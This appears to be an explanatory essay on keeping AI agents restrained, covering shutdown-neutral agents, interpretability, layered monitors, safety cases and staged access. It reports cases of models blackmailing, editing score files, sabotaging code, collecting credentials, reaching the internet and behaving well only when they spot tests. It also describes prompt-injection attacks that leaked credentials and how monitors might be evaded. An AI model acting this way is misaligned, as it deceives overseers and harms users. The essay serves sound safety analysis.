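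Thorstad's main complaint is that Thornley's agent collects less than an ordinary one. In one of the gridworlds, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run, but needs a long run to reach one worth 4. An ordinary agent takes the long run and gets 4, while Thornley's agent gets 3 on average. If the second coin is worth 100, the ordinary agent gets 100 and Thornley's averages 51. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss, because it compares the agent only with others that chose the same run length. They acknowledge that total coins would be closer to the everyday meaning of "usefulness".

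Thornley answers that such agents would do better in the real world, where run lengths are uncertain. They would plan as if nothing they did could change their chance of being shut down at each moment, much as a person might plan a career without being able to change the date of their death. Such an agent can still start a long project, but it won't devote any resources to making sure it survives to finish.

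In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers acknowledges that the proposal doesn't guarantee anything about new agents that the first one creates, a gap that Soares and colleagues would recognise. The first agent would create them if doing so looked worthwhile for every possible run length. He expects exact copies to share the original's neutrality. He also expects attempts to build a different kind of agent to be easy to notice, because the original wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide them.

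### What developers write down

As far as is publicly known, none of the leading developers builds its main models as quantilizers or trains them with these penalties. Instead, they describe in ordinary language how a model should behave, then train it to behave that way.

In the versions of its Model Spec published in late 2025, OpenAI tells its models not to adopt goals of their own, such as evading shutdown or accumulating computing power, data or credentials. For long jobs, the Model Spec says the model and the user should agree on a scope that covers which intermediate goals the model may pursue, how much time and money it may spend, when it has to ask for approval, and at what time or under what condition it has to stop.

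In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine the ability of the people responsible for it to correct, retrain or shut it down, and not to seek power without authorisation. Claude may object openly but shouldn't resist by lying or sabotage. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to put this ahead of its wider ethical judgement, because training could have given it bad values without anyone, including Claude, noticing. The constitution describes in words something Soares and colleagues had hoped for in 2015, a system that somehow understood that it might be flawed. They said that nobody was close to putting that into mathematics.

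Microsoft's draft Code of Conduct, with its rules about scope, extra access and shutdown, covers much of the same ground.

Rules written in ordinary language can cover cases that a formula would miss. A model that understands "don't cause side effects the user wouldn't want" can apply that rule to old customer records without needing three numerical scores. Publishing the rules also lets outsiders point to the specific rule a model broke and lets testers design tests around it.

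But a written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. The robot in the off-switch game defers because of its goal and its beliefs, whereas a developer who publishes rules still has to train the model to follow them, and the model may learn to do so only in situations like those in training. OpenAI had published its rule against accumulating credentials months before its agents collected credentials at Hugging Face. Even a clear sentence about scope didn't stop all of Astra's attacks in AISI's test.

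The formal designs have the same weakness at a different point. Taylor's bound applies only if the system samples from the trusted distribution, and Thornley's argument applies only if the agent has no preference about when it stops. A proof about a design doesn't show that a particular neural network has learned to follow it, so somebody has to verify that as well. Engineers can't enforce these limits from outside the model, as they can enforce halting with a counter, because the limits exist only in what the model has learned.

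An external limit can remain in place while developers check whether a system limits itself. Suppose an engineer retrains a repair agent to accept shutdown and to ask before it uses any machine that isn't on its list. A scheduler that ends each run after two hours works whether or not the retraining succeeded, so the engineer can leave it in place and collect evidence for as long as the agent's sandbox holds. The sandbox is also more likely to hold if the retraining succeeded, because the agent will try to escape less often.

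## What does understanding a system add, and how are the safeguards combined?

Suppose the engineer retrains the repair agent in three ways, and each version completes 10,000 test jobs without using the password it finds. The first version treats every unlisted server as off limits. The second has learned to spot test jobs and behaves well only in those. The third never works out what the password is for. All three have the same test record, but only the first should get more access.

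More tests of the same kind can't separate the restrained version from the one that spots tests, because both will pass. If the engineer starts out thinking the two are equally likely, another 10,000 clean runs leave them equally likely. Suppose a tool can detect signs of test recognition inside a model, and that it finds them in 80% of versions that spot tests and 10% of restrained ones. After a positive reading, the agent is 8 times as likely to be the version that spots tests as the restrained one (0.8/0.1), and after a negative reading, it is 4.5 times as likely to be the restrained one (0.9/0.2). The engineer learns more from either reading than from all the extra runs, provided the 80% and 10% are right. To estimate those figures, somebody has to try the tool on models whose motives are already known.

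Looking inside the model could also help the engineer set the right limits. If the model ignores the password because it can't use it, the sandbox is strong enough for now. If the model has recognised the password as a server login but hasn't needed it, the engineer should remove the password before the next job.

Understanding a fault can also show whether it will come back in another form. Training had sometimes rewarded OpenAI's agents for probing their tools, so patching one escape route may lead them to probe for another.

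### Reading words a model hasn't written

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers described a way to read some of what a model is processing but not saying. A language model works through text in layers. At each position in the text it holds a long list of numbers, which each layer adjusts, and the final list determines the next word. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a small change to the list in a middle layer, *h*ₗ, would change the final lists at that position and later ones. They average this over 1,000 texts:

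*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*ₗ

Multiplying a middle-layer list by *J*ₗ estimates its effect on the final lists, and the model's output step turns the result into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the model is inclined to produce at some point, even if they never appear in its answer. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table of rates of change.

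A word on the list might only reflect a decision the model makes elsewhere, so the researchers also tested the effect of changing the patterns. They asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider" partway through, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

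In the experiment most relevant to self-restraint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the model never blackmails him in this test, though some earlier models did. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to recognizing the test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

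So part of the model's good behaviour may have had the wrong cause, and nobody could have learned this from its clean record. The experiment doesn't show how often the model would blackmail a real executive, because suppressing those patterns may also have disturbed other processing.

The lens has also helped when the misbehaviour was already visible. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that held the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values, which suggests that the edit wasn't a mistake.

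The researchers tested the lens on a model that colleagues had deliberately trained to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the model's replies, but no such words for an unmodified model. However, a goal that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that develops by accident. Neel Nanda, who leads similar research at Google DeepMind, has independently replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public.

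In an earlier exercise, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only chat with the model failed. Because the successful teams could also search the training data, their success can't be attributed to reading the model's internal workings alone.

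The lens misses much of what happens inside the model. It finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it would miss one like "outside my authorised scope", which needs several words. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The patterns the lens detects make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers deleted them, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it almost lost the ability to reason in several steps. The lens may therefore be better at revealing an elaborate escape plan than a bad habit that takes one command.

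Developers could also make the lens less reliable by training against it. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model on what it would say if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect on its conduct. The model became less dishonest, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. Removing the patterns that corresponded to those words undid most of the improvement, so the words seem to have been connected to the behaviour. But if developers keep training until the lens shows reassuring words, those words become weaker evidence, just as exam results are a poorer measure of what pupils know once their teachers have seen the paper.

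### When written reasoning becomes less useful

A model's reasoning is easier to monitor when the model writes it down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can spot mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes "I'll copy the answer" before cheating is more monitorable than one that copies it without writing this.

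OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning had become less informative to monitors. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that monitoring written reasoning may work less well as models do more computation without showing it, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

OpenAI now combines several monitors. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes activation probes, which are programs that need little computing power and look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. If they find one, an AI reviewer reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If the reviewer also finds the behavior suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened.

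The simplest reason for doing this in steps is that serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose agents misbehave in one job in 10,000, and a probe catches 90% of those cases but also flags 1% of innocent jobs. In a million jobs, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000. Fewer than one flag in 100 is real, so without a second check to filter the flags, people would soon stop reading them.

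OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes have cleared. If the probes always miss a certain kind of misconduct, the sample has a 5% chance of including any one case and a 64% chance of including at least one of 20. Sampling can therefore help find recurring faults, but it is little help against an escape that has to happen only once. The most sensitive work, including OpenAI's largest training runs, goes straight to the reviewer. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

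Monitors also need to cover enough of an agent's work at once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited use by staff, in ways earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session. When it replayed some of the old situations, OpenAI found that the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases. This is encouraging, but the replay tested the safeguards on faults the developers already knew about.

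### Likelihood and damage

Because every method of understanding a model misses something, developers also limit what a mistake can do. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divided risk into two components. Roughly,

risk = likelihood of a failure × damage it could do

Anthropic says better training has steadily made harm less likely, while greater access keeps increasing the damage Claude could do. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but by May that access was routine.

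The expected loss from an agent's failures can rise even as the model improves. Suppose training cuts an agent's failure rate from 1 in 1,000 jobs to 1 in 10,000, but its new access raises the worst likely damage from $10,000 to $1 million. Multiplying the failure rate by the damage shows that the expected loss per job rises from $10 to $100. Anthropic judged in April that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage for a general release.

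Anthropic has published figures for several of its defences:

| Defence | Result | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the user to approve each action | Users approved about 93% of requests | People paid less attention as requests piled up |
| A sandbox on the user's computer | 84% fewer requests for approval | Claude can still damage files in its workspace |
| An automated check on Claude's actions | Caught about 83% of overeager actions | About 17% got through |
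| Training Opus 4.7 to resist planted instructions | About 0.1% of single attacks succeeded | 5–6% succeeded after 100 adaptive attempts |

Some defences can stop attacks that others miss. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that looked routine but told it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Training it to follow its user's wishes couldn't help, because the user had apparently asked for this, but blocking the connection or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would have prevented the leak.

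In another case, a file contained a hidden instruction for Claude to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the connection because Claude can't work without contacting Anthropic's servers. This time the barrier worked as designed, and the documents would have stayed inside if Claude had recognised the instruction as malicious. Anthropic has since added a filter that rejects requests using any key other than the user's.

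Multiplying likelihood by damage works well for losses that a company can absorb. But a 1 in 10 billion chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe also has an expected cost of $100. By the rule of three, developers would need 30 billion trials without a catastrophe to show that the chance was that low. For the largest harms, they can be more confident in a limit on the damage than in an estimate of its likelihood.

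### What a safety case would contain

A safety case has to show how all these defences combine. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have used such cases before. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers write a safety case before they start reinforcement learning on an advanced model. OpenAI's guidelines have three parts: alignment training, containment and monitoring (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

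For the payment program, the top claim might be that the agent will not cause serious harm outside its sandbox during a month of repairs. The case would then need something like this:

| Part | Claim | Evidence | What it needs from the other parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | The agent rarely tries to leave | Tests, internal readings and checks that training didn't reward cheating | Monitoring that catches cheating during training |
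| Containment | An attempt to leave usually fails | Attacks on the sandbox by capable testers | Honest effort from any AI system among the testers |
| Monitoring | Staff can stop an attempt before it does serious harm | Replays of past incidents and surprise drills | Readable reasoning, and records the agent can't alter |

A case can fail in the last column even if each part looks sound. For example, OpenAI has its strongest models attack its sandboxes. Their failure to find a way out is good evidence only if they tried as hard as an escaping agent would.

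Alignment training can also weaken monitoring. If an automated grader penalises bad intentions in an agent's written reasoning, the agent may learn to leave them out. OpenAI's guidelines therefore say that automated graders shouldn't see the reasoning. They also tell developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set levels at which training has to stop.

Containment can also interfere with monitoring. When Anthropic put one of its products in a virtual machine, customers' security software couldn't see what Claude was doing inside. Administrators can collect the records afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

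Suppose the agent tries to leave in 1 month out of 1,000, the sandbox fails 1% of the time, and the monitor misses 10% of escapes. Multiplying these gives a 1 in a million chance of an unnoticed escape in a given month. But an agent may try mainly when it has found a weakness, and an agent that can beat the sandbox may also be good at avoiding the monitor. If the sandbox fails in 10% of actual attempts and the monitor misses half of the escapes that follow, the chance is 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times as high. The safety case needs these conditional figures, and they are much harder to measure than the separate ones.

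It also needs to compare how long the safeguards take to respond with how long the harm takes. When an agent in training reached the internet in September, OpenAI's monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These steps add up to about 19 minutes, which is quick enough to interrupt a large theft of data but not the theft of a password.

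Someone has to judge whether the safety case is good enough. Under OpenAI's proposal, several senior managers would review it, and each could veto the training run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. However, these reviewers would all work for the company that wants the model. The managers responsible for the run would be answerable for the safety case in their performance reviews, and training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

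OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not later use by staff or customers. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks full implementation would be a huge improvement on current practice, but he doesn't know whether it would be enough.

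### Bacteria that need a synthetic nutrient

Biologists have combined barriers with built-in limits for half a century. In February 1975, after a voluntary pause on some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, researchers met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume them. They recommended matching containment to the estimated risk, and using both physical barriers and bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines along these lines in 1976.

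The usual NIH benchmark for this biological containment is that fewer than 1 in 100 million cells should escape the built-in limit. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so a strain that just meets the benchmark could produce 10,000 escapees per litre. The laboratory still needs walls and sterilisers to keep those cells from getting out.

Early strains depended on natural nutrients, which an escaped cell might find in its surroundings. In 2015, two teams made *E. coli* bacteria that can't build some essential proteins without a synthetic amino acid, which they can't find outside the laboratory.

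*Biocontainment of Genetically Modified Organisms by Synthetic Protein Design* (Daniel Mandell and colleagues, 2015) reports no escapees from its best strains at a detection limit of about 2 in a trillion cells. *Recoded Organisms Engineered to Depend on Synthetic Amino Acids* (Alexis Rovner and colleagues, 2015) also reports none among about 100 billion cells of one strain. By the rule of three, the upper bound on that strain's escape rate is 3 in 100 billion, roughly 300 times lower than the benchmark.

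Rovner's strain needed the synthetic amino acid in three essential proteins. A cell could escape this limit without three separate mutations, because one mutation in its protein-making machinery could let it use a natural amino acid in all three. The researchers therefore also deleted genes that made this possible. They could find and block this escape route because they understood how the limit worked. They could also check the result by reading the bacterium's DNA, but nobody can yet check an AI model's self-restraint in a comparable way.

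The comparison between bacteria and AI agents fails mainly because bacteria don't plan. Their mutations happen without regard to the barrier, while an AI agent can study its barrier and choose its next attempt accordingly. Bacteria also can't recognise an experiment and behave differently during it. Large tests of bacteria are also cheap, since 100 billion cells fit in a small flask, whereas 100 billion tests of an AI agent would cost $1 billion at one cent each.

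AI also has no obvious equivalent of the synthetic nutrient. An agent needs computing power, but it can rent or steal that from many places. Developers might make a model's weights unusable without a key that only they hold, but this wouldn't help if the agent stole the key or wrote a different program to do its work.

### Loosening limits as evidence accumulates

The NIH began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s, as experiments suggested that most of this research was less dangerous than people had feared. It kept strict containment for the most dangerous organisms. OpenAI also changes its safeguards in stages. During training, it relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring, and training runs have no live internet access. Staff get access to the model next, then the public, with a safety review before each step. As access grows, OpenAI relies more on alignment and controls in the surrounding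 system.

This means the company depends most on the model's alignment just when the model can do the most damage. It is hard to see an alternative if the model is to be useful to the public, but it makes the last review much more demanding than the first. For the repair agent, the stages might look like this:

| Access | Evidence needed before the next stage |
|---|---|
| A copy of the code, with no network | Testers with equally capable AI can't break out of the sandbox |
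| Approved libraries, through a service the agent can't change | The agent leaves planted passwords alone, with no sign that it has recognised the test |
| Permission to read the live program | Monitors stop planted violations before they could do serious harm |
| Permission to change the live program, with backups outside its reach | The engineer keeps collecting evidence and doesn't extend access automatically |

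A few rules would make such a plan harder to abuse:

1. **Set the standard before seeing the results.** Otherwise a team with a deadline can decide that whatever evidence it has is enough.
2. **Loosen one limit at a time, in ways that staff can reverse.** If something goes wrong, they then know which change to undo.
3. **Test the version that people will use.** After retraining or a large gain in ability, the agent goes back at least one stage until its developers have new evidence.
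4. **Tighten the limits as soon as the evidence gets worse.** Staff shouldn't have to prove that an agent is dangerous before they take away its access.

OpenAI has applied parts of this approach. In August 2026, it held back its largest training run while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller ones. Its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on dangerous capabilities, also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

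On November 30, OpenAI proposed a version for the whole industry in *People must remain in control of the future*. The company says developers should limit how far AI exceeds human intelligence, and raise the limit only as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, starting with evidence that they can monitor the model. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that month by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

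OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Better models have lower perplexity. A model that gives the correct piece a probability of one in four each time has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity is easier to compare across companies than a judgement about danger, but it averages over all kinds of text. OpenAI would therefore use other tests as well, because a model could be unusually good at hacking without crossing a threshold.

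A more basic objection is that the evidence may never be good enough, because it always comes from an agent that has less access than it would get at the next stage. The tools for reading models may also fall behind as models improve, as Astra's written reasoning suggests. OpenAI says that even a perfectly aligned AI could be impossible for humans to control if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

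This is more serious when the next stage allows more damage. Suppose each repair is worth $100 and a failure could cost at most $10,000. The repairs are worth doing if the failure rate is below 1%, which takes about 300 trials without a failure to show. If a failure could cost $10 billion, the rate has to be below 1 in 100 million, and showing that takes 300 million trials that resemble real use. The engineer could run the first test in a week, but most companies couldn't run the second.
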